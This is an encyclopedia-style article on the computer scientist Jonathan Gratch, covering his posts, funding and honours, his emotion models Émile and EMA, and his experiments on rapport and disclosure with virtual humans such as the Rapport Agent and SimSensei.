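# Jonathan Gratch: career and work in affective computing

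## Who is Jonathan Gratch, and what posts and honours has he held?

Jonathan Gratch is an American computer scientist who builds computer models of emotion and studies how people respond to machines that show it. He spent three decades at the University of Southern California (USC), most of them at its Institute for Creative Technologies (ICT), a US Army-sponsored research centre. In 2026 he moved to Vanderbilt University in Nashville. His field is affective computing, a name that comes from Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her 1995 paper *Affective Computing* defined it as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions".

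In *The field of Affective Computing*, Gratch (2021) defines the field as recognising, understanding, simulating and stimulating affective states, and he counts moods and personality traits as affect alongside momentary emotions. This definition leaves more room for machines that behave emotionally than Picard's proposal did. Expecting resistance, she asked who would want a computer that could "feel angry" at them, and told her readers that she was not proposing to build "emotional computers". Much of Gratch's research has been on simulating and stimulating affect. He has written programs that work out which emotion would make sense in a situation, and has run experiments on what people feel and do when a virtual human shows an emotion. A virtual human is a computer-controlled character with a body, speech and gestures that converses with people.

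### Education and posts

Gratch took a BA in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. His curriculum vitae dates the degree to May 1986, while a USC Dornsife faculty page, *Jonathan Gratch*, gives 1987. From fall 1989 he was a research assistant at the University of Illinois, where he earned a master's degree in May 1993 and a doctorate in June 1995, with a thesis on making learned knowledge speed up a problem solver instead of slowing it down. In the same years he did work unrelated to emotion as a consultant for the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, on scheduling the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to communicate with its spacecraft.

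He joined USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) in August 1995 to work on simulated agents that cooperate and on real-time planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In June 2000 he moved to ICT, then about a year old, and stayed there for the rest of his time at USC.

| From | Post | Faculty title |
|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | Computer scientist, ISI | Research assistant professor of computer science |
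| June 2000 | Project leader, ICT | Research assistant professor of computer science |
| July 2006 | Project leader, ICT | Research associate professor of computer science |
| March 2007 | Associate director, ICT | Research associate professor of computer science |
| November 2012 | Associate director, ICT | Research associate professor of computer science and psychology |
| September 2013 | Director, ICT | Research professor of computer science and psychology |

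USC added psychology to Gratch's professorship in 2012 and "media arts and practice" later. The addition of psychology is more revealing because by then he was publishing experiments on human subjects as well as software.

A research professor at an American university is a faculty member whose main job is research, with teaching second. The post is usually outside the tenure system, and its holder typically has to raise much of the money, often including salary, from outside grants. Gratch developed one graduate course, on affective computing, and taught it eight times between 2006 and 2020, then again in spring 2026. For part of that time he shared the teaching with Stacy Marsella, the computer scientist with whom he built his best-known emotion models.

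As director, Gratch ran ICT's research on virtual humans, not the institute itself. That research covers more than emotion, since a character that can hold a conversation has to recognise speech, produce language, move its face and body, and keep its place in a story. *Emotion and Virtual Human Research* also lists intelligent tutoring, interactive narrative, and immersive graphics and sound among the parts that the project combined. Much of his job was therefore bringing people together. In *Twenty-Five Years of Research in Affective Computing*, a retrospective of his time at the institute, Gratch (2025) names six researchers he helped recruit, including Louis-Philippe Morency, who worked with him on machine learning of nonverbal behaviour; Skip Rizzo, who directs medical virtual reality at ICT; and the psychologist Gale Lucas.

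### ICT, the Army and Hollywood

ICT is a University Affiliated Research Center of the US Army (Bathurst, 2026, *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans*). Such a centre belongs to a university but has a long-term relationship with a part of the Defense Department, which pays it to maintain expertise the department expects to keep needing. ICT's expertise is in simulation, which the Army uses mainly for training.

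The Mission Rehearsal Exercise, ICT's first major research prototype, was an attempt to train young soldiers to make decisions in front of other people. This required simulated people who reacted sensibly to whatever the trainee did. The trainee faced a curved screen 8 feet high and 30 feet wide, with surround sound, and dealt with virtual humans who responded emotionally to the trainee's decisions. Gratch and Marsella supplied the emotional component.

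The Army wanted film-makers involved because of the same problem. Directors, writers and set designers know how to make an audience care about what happens to a character, which most computer scientists don't. But every reaction in a film is scripted in advance, and a training exercise can't work that way. Gratch writes in the retrospective that cinema evokes strong emotion but requires a fixed story, while interactive technology gives users freedom but often produces a meandering and boring story.

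He and Kim LeMasters, then ICT's creative director, started the Gunslinger project to see whether they could have both. LeMasters, who Gratch says contributed to the screenplay of the original *Westworld* film, put together a team that included Hollywood cinematographers and production designers. ICT's director at the time, Dick Lindheim, arranged with Paramount Pictures to build a period saloon on the studio's backlot. The virtual characters on the set were modelled on ICT staff. Randall Hill, now the institute's executive director, was the villain, and Rizzo was the bartender.

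In early tests the visitors did not know what to do next, so the storytellers had the characters suggest actions. A visitor who took up a suggestion felt free to choose, but that freedom was partly an illusion because the plot then moved along a path the team had already designed. Gratch presents the project as a testbed for research on how story, setting and several senses combine. He reports a design lesson but no measurements, so the project is better evidence of how ICT worked than of what the method achieved. It also led to an invitation for him to sit on a panel with the creators of HBO's *Westworld*.

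### Who paid for the research

Gratch's CV lists 44 grants and contracts between 1997 and 2025, nearly all with dollar amounts. The listed amounts total about $27 million.

| Funder | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| US Army offices and laboratories | 18 | $10.0 million |
| DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | 2 | $5.0 million |
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | 5 | $3.9 million |
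| National Science Foundation (NSF) | 9 | $3.7 million |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 2 | $2.8 million |
| National Institutes of Health | 1 | $0.4 million |
| Honda and Fujitsu | 3 | $0.3 million |
| Others | 4 | $0.6 million |

The Army total leaves out one grant from 2014–2017, probably worth about $1.7 million, because its figure contains a misprint. The NSF total leaves out a theatre project for which the CV gives no sum. The totals may also include money that went to colleagues on grants where Gratch was a co-investigator, such as the largest one, $4.3 million from DARPA for detecting psychological distress from people's behaviour. These problems don't change the overall picture. Defence money makes up about four-fifths of the total, and the share is the same if one counts only the grants that Gratch led.

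The Army was already funding Gratch's work on emotion in 1997, while he was still at ISI. The first award, from the Army Research Institute, was for "Emotional Synthetic Forces", synthetic forces being the computer-generated soldiers and crews in a military simulation. Between 2002 and 2009 the Army put about $5.2 million into a Stress and Emotion Project, which he led. From 2018 the Office of the Secretary of Defense gave $2.5 million for a study of how organisations change when people deal with one another through autonomous machines.

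Some of this work was closer to social psychology than to weapons or training. In 2007 and 2008 the Army paid $100,000 a year for a project called "Is rapport in the eye, ear, or mind of the beholder?", and NSF was funding his rapport research in the same period. Still, a career of this kind would have been hard to sustain on civilian money alone, since NSF's nine grants over two decades add up to less than the one DARPA project.

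### Journal, association and students

Gratch was the first editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*, from 2010 to 2014, and chaired its steering committee from 2015 to 2017. He calls the journal's founding his proudest example of helping the field to grow. When he stepped down as editor, its impact factor, roughly the number of citations a recent article receives in a year, was 3.5. By the time of his CV it had reached 14. Much of that rise came after his editorship, in years when machine learning research as a whole was expanding, so he can take less credit for it than for the journal's founding.

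He was also president of the HUMAINE Association from 2009 to 2011, after two years as president-elect. The association grew out of a European Union research network on emotion and human–machine interaction, in which Gratch had held a small grant. It is now called the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing (AAAC), according to *Jonathan Gratch* from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies.

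His other posts span psychology and computer science. He has been an associate editor of two psychology journals, *Emotion Review* and *Affective Science*, and of a computer science journal, the *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems*. He co-edited the *Handbook of Affective Computing* (2015) with Rafael Calvo, Sidney D'Mello and Arvid Kappas. He co-chaired the main affective computing conference in 2019 and was general chair of the International Society for Research on Emotion's meeting in 2022. He also sat on two National Academies committees on behavioural and social research for the military.

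By his own count in 2025, Gratch had supervised ten doctoral students to completion, sat on fifty dissertation committees and mentored seven postdoctoral researchers. His students' dissertation topics changed as his own interests did. Wenji Mao wrote in 2006 about how a program can judge who deserves credit or blame. Celso de Melo wrote in 2012 about how one party's emotions affect another's decisions, and Lixing Huang wrote in 2013 about modelling nonverbal behaviour. The next three dissertations on Gratch's CV, by Zahra Nazari, Johnathan Mell and Emmanuel Johnson between 2017 and 2021, are all about negotiation with machines or training for it.

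Former students have gone to the Army Research Laboratory, the universities of Florida and Central Florida, and research groups at Google, Meta and Spotify. Two of the postdocs, Lucas and Ning Wang, stayed on as ICT researchers. The laboratory also regularly hosted visitors. Gratch's retrospective lists forty-three, while his CV lists more than fifty, including eleven each from the University of Twente in the Netherlands and the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany, and six from the French Military Academy.

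### Honours

Gratch's first major prize was the 2010 Autonomous Agents Research Award, which he shared with Marsella. The artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), then called SIGART and now SIGAI, gives the award to researchers whose current work is influencing the study of autonomous agents, which are programs that perceive and act on their own. The committee praised their emotion modelling and social simulation, and credited them with a new way of validating computer models of human emotion (ACM SIGAI, *Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella (2010 Autonomous Agents Research Award)*, 2024). It was fair to single out validation, since checking a program's emotions against people's is much harder than making them plausible. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies (2010) announced the prize as joint recognition of its virtual human research, led by Gratch,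 and its social simulation research, led by Marsella.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence elected Gratch a fellow in 2014, citing his contributions to "affective computing, virtual human research and autonomous systems". The Cognitive Science Society made him a fellow in 2017. Gratch regards both elections as recognition of the theoretical side of his emotion models. That fits the Cognitive Science Society well, as its members study how minds work and have no particular stake in virtual characters. The AAAC made him a fellow in 2021. Because he had led that association, this fellowship is perhaps weaker evidence of outside esteem than the other two, though it reflects the judgement of the people who know his work best.

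One of the two awards he received in 2022 was the Influential Paper Award of the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS), which his CV lists as a "most influential paper award". It recognised "A domain-independent framework for modeling emotion", which Gratch and Marsella published in *Cognitive Systems Research* in 2004. The paper set out their approach to EMA (for "Emotion and Adaptation"), a model in which emotions arise from judging what events mean for one's goals. In the citation, IFAAMAS's *Awards* (2022), the committee credited the paper with influencing work ranging from games that respond to a player's emotions to tutoring systems. It also called EMA the first model of complex emotions "with high accuracy", but did not give a figure or explain what the accuracy referred to. The claim of influence, which is what the award recognises, is safer.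 The foundation honoured one other paper that year, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's on computing the best strategy to commit to in a game.

Gratch's other 2022 award was the Integrative Affective Science Award of the Society for Affective Science, given for research that combines different approaches to emotion. The society brings together emotion researchers, many of them psychologists, so Gratch received awards that year from both emotion researchers and people who build agents.

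### The move to Vanderbilt

Gratch announced on his USC page that he would move to Vanderbilt in fall 2026 and recruit doctoral students there. By February, the Psychology of Technology Institute (2026), a research network whose advisory board he sits on, listed him as professor of computer science and psychology at both universities. On 9 October, Vanderbilt's College of Connected Computing posted a USC profile of him by Matilda Bathurst, "Three Decades of Building the Emotional Machine", on its *News* page. The profile opens with his arrival at USC in 1995, when he had no idea that he would spend the next thirty years working on emotion.

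He is now a professor in Vanderbilt University's College of Connected Computing. Vanderbilt still described the college as new in March 2025, when its *College Of Connected Computing* news page reported a $25 million gift from John Arnold, a trustee, and Laura Arnold. Gratch belongs to a group of five faculty members under Rachael Jack who combine computing with the behavioural and brain sciences. One of their questions, according to Vanderbilt's *Computational Mind & Behavior* page, is how people and intelligent systems influence one another emotionally and socially. His title there is "Professor", without the "research" that preceded it for thirty years at USC.

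## How did a researcher in machine planning come to model emotion?

When Gratch arrived at USC in 1995, he had spent six years studying why planners sometimes get slower as they learn. By 2000 he was using a planner's record of its goals, and of what threatened them, to work out what a simulated person would feel.

### Learning that slows a planner down

A planner can waste a lot of time on sequences of actions that lead nowhere. In the 1980s researchers began to have planners learn from these dead ends, often by forming control rules, which make the planner skip certain choices in certain situations. But the planner has to check a rule's conditions even when the rule doesn't apply. Suppose a rule saves 40 milliseconds on 10% of problems and takes 5 milliseconds to check on every problem. It saves only 4 milliseconds per problem on average, so the planner ends up 1 millisecond slower per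 problem, even though the rule helps whenever it applies.

Researchers call this the utility problem. Gratch wrote his thesis on it under Gerald DeJong, a computer scientist at Illinois. Gratch (1995) explains in *On efficient approaches to the utility problem in adaptive problem solving* that general-purpose problem solvers had worked in complex real applications only after a tedious cycle of manual adjustment. Learning offered a way to automate that cycle, but even learning systems designed with the utility problem in mind could do serious harm.

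PRODIGY/EBL, a leading system of the time, estimated a rule's savings from a single example and ignored the ways in which rules affect one another. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, replaced its estimates with a statistical test. Their program works through a random sample of training problems as follows:

1. It looks for wasted search in each problem and proposes rules that would have avoided it. The planner does not obey these candidate rules yet.
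2. For each candidate, it adds up the time the planner spent on paths the rule would have cut off, then subtracts the time needed to check the rule. Because the candidates don't change the search, a single run gives a figure for all of them.
3. It averages these figures over successive problems until the evidence is strong enough. It then drops any candidate that is clearly harmful and adopts the best of those that clearly help.
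4. After adopting a rule it throws away the statistics on the remaining candidates and starts again, because a rule's value depends on which other rules are in force.

"Strong enough" means that the variance of the savings, divided by the square of their average, is less than n/a², where n is the number of problems seen and a depends on the confidence required (about 1.64 for 90%). The program waits until this condition is met. A rule that saves 2 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10, needs 68 problems, while one that saves 5 milliseconds with the same spread needs 11.

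Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with four rival methods in three artificial domains, and no rival outperformed it in any of them. In one domain COMPOSER succeeded by learning no rules. The planner took 346 seconds to solve 100 test problems without learned rules, and more than 6,000 seconds with the rules that three of the rivals had adopted.

### The Deep Space Network

In 1996 Gratch and DeJong published a general form of the method, in which the proposed change can be any alteration to a problem solver. The same year, Gratch and Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported in *Adaptive Problem-Solving for Large-Scale Scheduling Problems* that they had used it on a prototype scheduler for the 26-metre antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network, in California, Spain and Australia. A separate group at the laboratory had built the scheduler.

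Requirements differed by satellite. Nimbus-7, a weather satellite, had to have at least four 15-minute sessions a day, no more than five hours apart. An antenna can serve only one satellite at a time, and only while that satellite is in view. Scheduling a typical week involved about 700 yes-or-no choices and 1,300 constraints. The scheduler's designers could combine their search methods in nearly 3,000 ways, and an expert had picked one combination by trial and error. Trying every combination on fifty problems would have taken about 450 days of computer time.

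COMPOSER tried changes a few at a time, using 300 training problems. Over eighty runs, it cut the average time to solve a problem, or to prove that it had no solution, from 80 seconds to 40. The best run cut it to 24. Of the 370 changes COMPOSER adopted, 3% made the scheduler slower, within the 5% that Gratch and Chien had allowed. About half the improvement came from dropping most of a preliminary calculation. The expert had included it to shorten the later search, but it took more time than it saved, which was another case of the utility problem.

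These results are less impressive on harder problems. Gratch and Chien had few real schedules to work with, so they made new problems by recombining real weeks of data, and left out any that a large set of methods all failed to solve within five minutes. When they put the hard problems back, the average time fell only from 156 seconds to 146. The study is good evidence that the method could improve on an expert's design, but it doesn't show that NASA's daily operations ran faster.

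### Fearless soldiers

At ISI, Gratch worked on planners that must act before they finish planning, and on what happens when several agents' plans interfere with each other. His group applied much of this work to military simulation, building software commanders that planned attacks by Apache helicopters.

Army doctrine called for the helicopters to suppress ground forces along the way with artillery or rockets. But the simulated ground forces, in a program called ModSAF, had no fear. When someone fired at them, they immediately opened fire on every target nearby, so suppression made them more dangerous. Gratch warned in *Modeling the Interplay Between Emotion and Decision-Making* (2000) that a student could wrongly conclude that suppression doesn't work. A special rule could have fixed this one behaviour, but Gratch wanted something more general, because psychologists had found regularities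 in what causes emotions and in how emotions affect behaviour.

In his retrospective, Gratch credits his mentor, Paul Rosenbloom, with first suggesting that he add emotion to Soar. Soar, which Rosenbloom helped create, is a cognitive architecture, a software framework that provides the same basic memory and decision-making mechanisms for many different tasks. The "Emotional Synthetic Forces" grant, which Gratch lists at $294,000 for 1997–2000, supported the work.

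### Émile: reading emotions from a plan

Émile, the model Gratch presented in 2000, is named after Rousseau's treatise on education. It draws on appraisal theory from psychology, which holds that emotions arise from judging what an event means for one's goals. For example, two soldiers on opposite sides who watch the same helicopter crash will feel very different emotions.

Earlier programs used this idea, but their developers had to describe the important events separately for each subject. Clark Elliott's program, for example, had a structure for recognising a last-moment touchdown in a Northwestern University football game. Émile analyses the plan instead of the event. A planner already keeps track of which step achieves which goal and which other actions might undo it, so a small set of general rules can identify emotions in any subject the planner can handle.

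In Gratch's example, two roommates share one car. Jack wants to drive to the shop and buy a lottery ticket, so the car has to stay at home until he leaves. Then Steve says he is taking it to the beach. Émile calculates how important each goal is and how likely it is to succeed, and derives five emotions from these values. Hope is the goal's importance times the probability of success, and fear is its importance times the probability of failure. Anger is importance times the probability that another agent's action will spoil the plan. Joy and distress equal the goal's full importance, because by then the outcome is certain.

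If keeping the car at home has an importance of 10 and a 90% chance of success, Jack's hope is 9. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Steve takes the car and, if Steve does, a 20% chance that Jack could find another solution. Jack's chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 34%, and his hope is replaced by a fear of 6.6 and an anger of 8. In Gratch's demonstration, Steve does drive off, and Jack says in an angry voice, "I want to kill-my-roommate."

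Émile connects to Gratch's thesis on steering a planner's search. He proposed that Émile could direct the planner's effort to whichever part of the plan was producing the strongest emotion. He had also experimented with planners that ignored conflicts between their goals when their simulated mood was bad.

The demonstration was limited. Gratch had not yet written down the army aviation knowledge that Émile needed, so he used roommates instead of commanders. His agents did not have to read faces, because the program told each one what the other was expressing. Most importantly, Émile included little about coping, which is how a person responds to an emotion by acting on the world or by changing their own beliefs and goals. Gratch's example of coping was a man who, to feel less guilty, dehumanises someone he has wronged.

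### Marsella and the Mission Rehearsal Exercise

Stacy Marsella, who also worked at ISI, had started instead with how emotions affect behaviour. He had built characters for *Carmen's Bright IDEAS*, an interactive drama meant to help mothers of children with cancer. In *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, Gratch and Marsella note that computer scientists had done far less work on the effects of emotion than on its causes, perhaps because psychologists had described the effects less precisely. Gratch and Marsella combined their systems, using Émile to work out the emotions and Marsella's model to turn them into behaviour.

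The Mission Rehearsal Exercise was well suited to a plan-based model of emotion, because nobody could write a reaction in advance to every decision a trainee might make. In such a model, if the trainee gives an order that removes a step a character was relying on, the character's chance of success drops and its hope turns to fear, even if no programmer anticipated that order. The characters' emotions ran in Soar, so the project also finally carried out Rosenbloom's suggestion.

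### How EMA works

The partnership produced the EMA model. *A Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* (Gratch and Marsella, 2004) set it out, and *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) revised it and explained how emotions change from moment to moment.

EMA starts from a representation of the agent's situation, which Marsella and Gratch call the causal interpretation. It contains past events, the present state of the world and possible future actions, with links showing which actions make others possible and which would prevent them. Each state has a utility, which is how much the agent wants or dislikes it, and future states also have a probability. The causal interpretation also records what each agent believes and intends. *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, Gratch and Marsella's appendix to the 2004 paper, describes these representations.

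EMA then appraises every item in the picture at once. For each item, it checks whether the item matters and from whose point of view, how desirable and likely it is, whether the agent could have expected it, and who deserves the credit or blame. It also checks whether the agent can control the outcome and whether the outcome might change without the agent's intervention. Particular combinations of answers correspond to particular emotions.

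| Emotion | Pattern in the 2009 version of EMA |
|---|---|
| Surprise | Unexpected |
| Hope | Desirable, uncertain |
| Joy | Desirable, certain |
| Fear | Undesirable, uncertain |
| Sadness | Undesirable, certain |
| Anger | Undesirable, someone else's doing, at least partly controllable |
| Guilt | Undesirable for someone else, the agent's own doing |

The intensity of an emotion about a threat depends on the threat's likelihood multiplied by the utility of the goal at stake. EMA also combines all current emotions into a slowly changing mood and adds this mood back to each emotion's intensity. If an event gives equal cause for hope and fear, an agent in a fearful mood will concentrate on the fear.

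Marsella and Gratch illustrate the model with an incident that occurred while they were filming actors for a study of gestures. A pigeon flew in through the window, and in 2.6 seconds one actor looked surprised, backed away, raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, and then put a hand to her mouth in apparent concern for it.

In the simulation, an unexpected sound produces surprise, so the agent looks for the cause and finds a bird approaching. It infers that the bird might attack. Suppose injury has a utility of −10, the chance of an attack is 50%, and an attack would cause injury half the time. The chance of injury is then 25%, so the emotion's intensity is 2.5. The bird is too close to hit, so the agent has little control and the emotion is fear. The agent backs away.

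The agent now has room to swing the umbrella. The intensity is still 2.5, but control has risen, so the fear becomes anger. The agent plans to strike, and if that has an 80% chance of stopping the bird, the risk of injury falls to 5% and the intensity to 0.5. Then the bird gets caught in the other actor's hair. The threat to the agent drops to zero, but the bird is now hurt. If the agent gives the bird's injury a utility of −3, the intensity is 3 because the injury is certain, and the agent moves to help.

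Backing away, planning a strike and helping the bird are all coping strategies that change the world. EMA gives priority to planning, acting or looking for more information when the agent has control, and to waiting when the situation may change by itself. When neither applies, it uses strategies that change the agent's own mind. An agent with no umbrella and nowhere to run might use wishful thinking and lower its estimate of the chance of injury from 25% to 10%. Its fear then drops from 2.5 to 1, although the bird is as dangerous as before. An agent can also care less about a threatened goal, shift the blame or find something good in a bad outcome. Each strategy changes the agent's picture of the situation, which EMA then appraises, and the cycle repeats.

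This cycle is also Marsella and Gratch's answer to a dispute in psychology. Some appraisal theorists explain fast and slow emotions by proposing separate fast and slow kinds of appraisal, and Klaus Scherer has argued that the checks happen in a fixed order. In EMA, appraisal is always fast and all the checks run in parallel. Emotions take time to develop because perceiving, reasoning and acting take time. This is simpler, but Marsella and Gratch show that the rival theories can also explain the pigeon sequence, and admit that they cannot yet say how to decide between them.

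### Did EMA match people, and did emotion help?

In the main test of EMA, a 2005 study, Gratch and Marsella compared the model's output with people's reports of how they would feel and cope in imagined stressful episodes that unfolded in stages. They describe the agreement as good. The study also led them to change how the model assigns anger. The original version followed a well-known classification of emotions by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins and did not consider control, but the 2009 version does. This counts in the model's favour, since human data could show that part of it was wrong. Still, people's actual reactions may differ from the ones they report for an imagined situation.

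The pigeon example is much weaker evidence, and Marsella and Gratch say that it is no substitute for an experiment. It is a single episode, and they set some of the timings from the video that the model was supposed to explain. They also rely on a rule written specially for the example to infer that the bird might attack. Even so, the model gets the ending wrong, labeling the agent's reaction to the injured bird as anger when the actor seemed to feel something closer to empathy.

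In his retrospective, Gratch makes the stronger claim that EMA showed agents with emotional mechanisms behaving more adaptively than agents that relied only on deliberate reasoning. Showing this would require giving the same tasks to agents with and without emotion and comparing their performance. The tests described in the 2009 paper instead compare EMA with people, and the paper leaves to future work whether the model makes sound decisions by a rational standard. The Émile demonstration also had no unemotional agent for comparison. In *The Architectural Role of Emotion in Cognitive Systems*, Gratch and Marsella argue that appraisal theory can guide the design of intelligent systems, which is plausible but isn't a measurement of how well such systems perform. Wishful thinking also makes an agent's beliefs less accurate, even though this makes the agent more human.

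The 2009 paper better supports a narrower engineering claim. Marsella and Gratch report that large systems were easier to build when every component of a virtual human used the same appraisal questions. Perception, planning and language are handled by separate components, but each has to judge whether something is desirable or expected and whether the virtual human can cope with it.

### The case against hand-built emotion

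The main objection to EMA is that a modeller has to specify so much of it, including the states, the actions and their effects, and how much each matters to the agent. With enough freedom over those choices, a modeller can probably reproduce almost any sequence of emotions after the fact. Marsella and Gratch also enter the timings of actions by hand, and they acknowledge that this gives them a lot of room to fit EMA to data.

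The objection also concerns the theory. Psychologists disagree about whether appraisal causes emotion, forms part of it, or merely explains a bodily reaction afterwards. EMA assumes it is the cause and has no model of the body. Appraisal theories are also vague. Broekens and DeGroot (2006), in *Formalizing Cognitive Appraisal*, argue that they lack the detail a programmer needs, which makes it hard to tell whether a program implements them correctly. If EMA fails a test, the fault could lie with the theory, with how Gratch and Marsella filled in its gaps, or with their description of the situation.

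Marsella and Gratch concede much of this. They call the description of the pigeon episode their best guess at what was in the actor's mind, and treat mood as a stand-in for bodily processes that they don't yet know how to model. They respond that writing a program forces a theorist to make definite choices that a verbal theory can avoid, and that the results can then be compared with people. They suggest tying the timings to known human reaction times and testing the model in situations with clear rules, such as games, which leave less room for interpretation.

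The correction to anger came from this kind of comparison. *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, which Gratch later wrote with Reisenzein, Hudlicka and other colleagues, proposed going further by cataloguing the assumptions behind each theory of emotion and writing the theories in formal languages that don't depend on any particular program. Researchers could then check a theory separately from the code, although someone would still have to describe each new situation by hand.

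## What did his experiments with virtual humans find?

EMA could calculate when a character should be afraid or angry. In his retrospective, Gratch recalls that the model raised the question of whether people would treat simulated emotions as if they were real. He spent much of the next two decades testing this with virtual humans, whose expressions he could change while keeping everything else the same. People responded socially to these characters, but they worried less about being judged by a computer than by a person, and felt less guilty about taking advantage of a computer.

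### Nodding at the right moment

The first experiments were about rapport, the sense of connection that people build in conversation partly through nods, gaze and well-timed feedback. In 2006, *Virtual Rapport*, by Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, presented the Rapport Agent, a virtual listener that gave this kind of feedback without understanding what the speaker said.

Stereo cameras tracked the speaker's head, using software that Louis-Philippe Morency had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The software recognised nods and shakes, and because the speaker sat in a fixed chair, the agent could also estimate posture from the head's position. A second program measured the loudness of the voice, and its pitch every 20 milliseconds, to find moments when a human listener would be likely to nod, such as after a drop in pitch.

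The agent then chose a response at random from a weighted set. At one of these moments it might nod with probability 0.6 or glance upwards with probability 0.2, as long as it was looking straight ahead. It also copied the speaker's changes of posture and gaze. An earlier version always gave the same response to the same cue, which made people feel they were talking to a robot.

Gratch and his colleagues tested the Rapport Agent on 28 ICT employees, who each watched a Sylvester and Tweety cartoon and described it to a character on a screen. Sixteen spoke to the agent, and the other twelve to a character that moved its head and body at random and never nodded. People typically talked to the agent for 189 seconds, compared with 99 for the other character, and stumbled less often. But only about 30% of those who spoke to the agent felt a connection with their listener, which was not significantly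 different from the other group, and several found the nodding distracting.

This left open whether the timing of the nods mattered, since the comparison character didn't nod at all. Gratch, Wang and colleagues recruited 131 people in Los Angeles for a larger experiment, reported in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (2007). Each speaker retold two scenes from a sexual harassment training video to one of four listeners. One was a character that replayed the movements the Rapport Agent had made for an earlier speaker, so it nodded just as often but at the wrong moments.

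| Listener | Speakers | Rapport (0–8) | Trustworthiness (0–7) | Filled pauses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, face to face | 20 | 5.53 | 4.89 | 3.60 |
| Rapport Agent | 24 | 5.04 | 3.65 | 5.66 |
| Character replaying earlier nods | 24 | 4.79 | 4.56 | 6.08 |
| Character copying a hidden person's movements | 20 | 4.46 | 4.40 | 6.89 |

Gratch and his colleagues concluded that the Rapport Agent was as good as a human listener at creating rapport. A safer conclusion is that the experiment was too small to show a difference between them, and speakers trusted the agent significantly less than a person. Oddly, the character that copied a hidden human listener's movements got the lowest rapport score. One likely reason is that these listeners often reacted with their faces, while the system transmitted only head movements and posture.

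The evidence on timing is thin. Across the full groups, no measure differed significantly between the Rapport Agent and the character with mistimed nods. Differences appeared only when the researchers compared twelve matched pairs of speakers who had seen the same sequence of nods. Speakers who saw the mistimed version used about twice as many filled pauses, such as "um" (15.8 against 8.0). They also said more, averaging 459 words against 299, which complicates the 2006 study's use of longer stories as a sign of engagement. They stumbled 4.8 times per hundred words, against 3.9 for the other speakers. Good timing probably makes speakers more fluent, but the experiment didn't show that it makes them feel more rapport.

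In both studies, the researchers also told speakers that the character was showing a real listener's movements. The results therefore show that a program can produce effective nods, but not that people respond to nods they know came from a program.

Morency and Gratch later used machine learning on human data to predict when a listener would give feedback. They found that people disclosed more personal information to virtual humans that gave appropriate feedback. In *Can Virtual Human Build Rapport and Promote Learning?* (2009), however, Wang and Gratch found that a virtual human could build rapport with learners without improving their results.

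### SimSensei and its interviews

The rapport research led to SimSensei, a virtual interviewer that screens people for mental health problems. Morency and Skip Rizzo managed the project, and Gratch worked with the psychologist Gale Lucas on collecting data and testing the system. SimSensei was meant for people who were reluctant to seek ordinary care. It begins with easy questions, such as where the person is from, then asks about symptoms like poor sleep, and ends with a more cheerful question, such as what the person is most proud of. Throughout the interview, it nods, asks follow-up questions and offers sympathy.

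The team first studied face-to-face interviews to build a library of questions and reactions. Hidden operators then ran the virtual interviewer from another room, choosing when it should speak, nod, ask for more detail or say it was sorry. Finally, the team used the operators' choices to train an automatic version. The project's dataset is called DAIC-WOZ, which combines the initials of Distress Analysis Interview Corpus with an abbreviation of "Wizard of Oz", the researchers' term for a study with a hidden operator. It contains more than 140 interviews, and researchers widely use it to develop and compare programs that detect depression.

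The way the team collected these interviews may give such programs a shortcut. If a participant said something sad, the operator might have made the interviewer say "I'm sorry to hear that". A program trained on the whole transcript could learn to detect this reply rather than signs of depression in the participant's own speech. It would then score well partly because a human had already noticed the distress, and might do much worse with another interviewer. Comparing it with a program trained on the participant's words alone would help show how much this matters.

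### Would people tell a computer more?

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues used SimSensei, a virtual interviewer, to test whether people are more open when they think nobody is watching. They told some of their 239 adult participants that artificial intelligence controlled the interviewer, and told the rest that a colleague in another room was operating it like a puppet and could see and hear them. In each group, the interviewer was actually automatic for some people and had a hidden operator for the others.

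People who believed they were talking to a computer scored lower on a questionnaire about fear of being judged than people who believed a human controlled the interviewer (16.5 versus 18.6). They also tried less to present themselves in a good light (56.3 versus 59.8). Who actually controlled the interviewer made no significant difference to either score. One participant who believed the interviewer was automatic said that "a human being would be judgmental".

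These differences are modest. The paper reports an effect size of 0.75 standard deviations for fear of judgement, but its test statistic implies about 0.4. The researchers also excluded 85 of the 239 people, apparently most of them because they later gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the interviewer. This makes the comparison less reliable, because the people left in the two groups may have differed in other ways.

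The questionnaires measured how comfortable people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. In a companion article led by Lucas, people who thought the interviewer was automated also revealed more personal details. Lucas told USC Today that people will admit different things in person and anonymously. But neither group spoke to a human interviewer, so the 2014 experiment compares being alone with being watched. It still gives designers a reason not to hide that a virtual human is a machine. Gratch says on his website that emphasising an agent's "computerness" can have important benefits.

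### What the military study compared

American service members returning from deployment fill in a health questionnaire that goes into their military record. Many worry that reporting symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) will harm their careers. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, tested whether service members would report more symptoms to SimSensei, a virtual interviewer. In the first study, 24 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan each answered questions about three core symptoms on the official form, on an anonymous version and in a SimSensei interview. On average they reported 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on the anonymous one and 0.79 to SimSensei.

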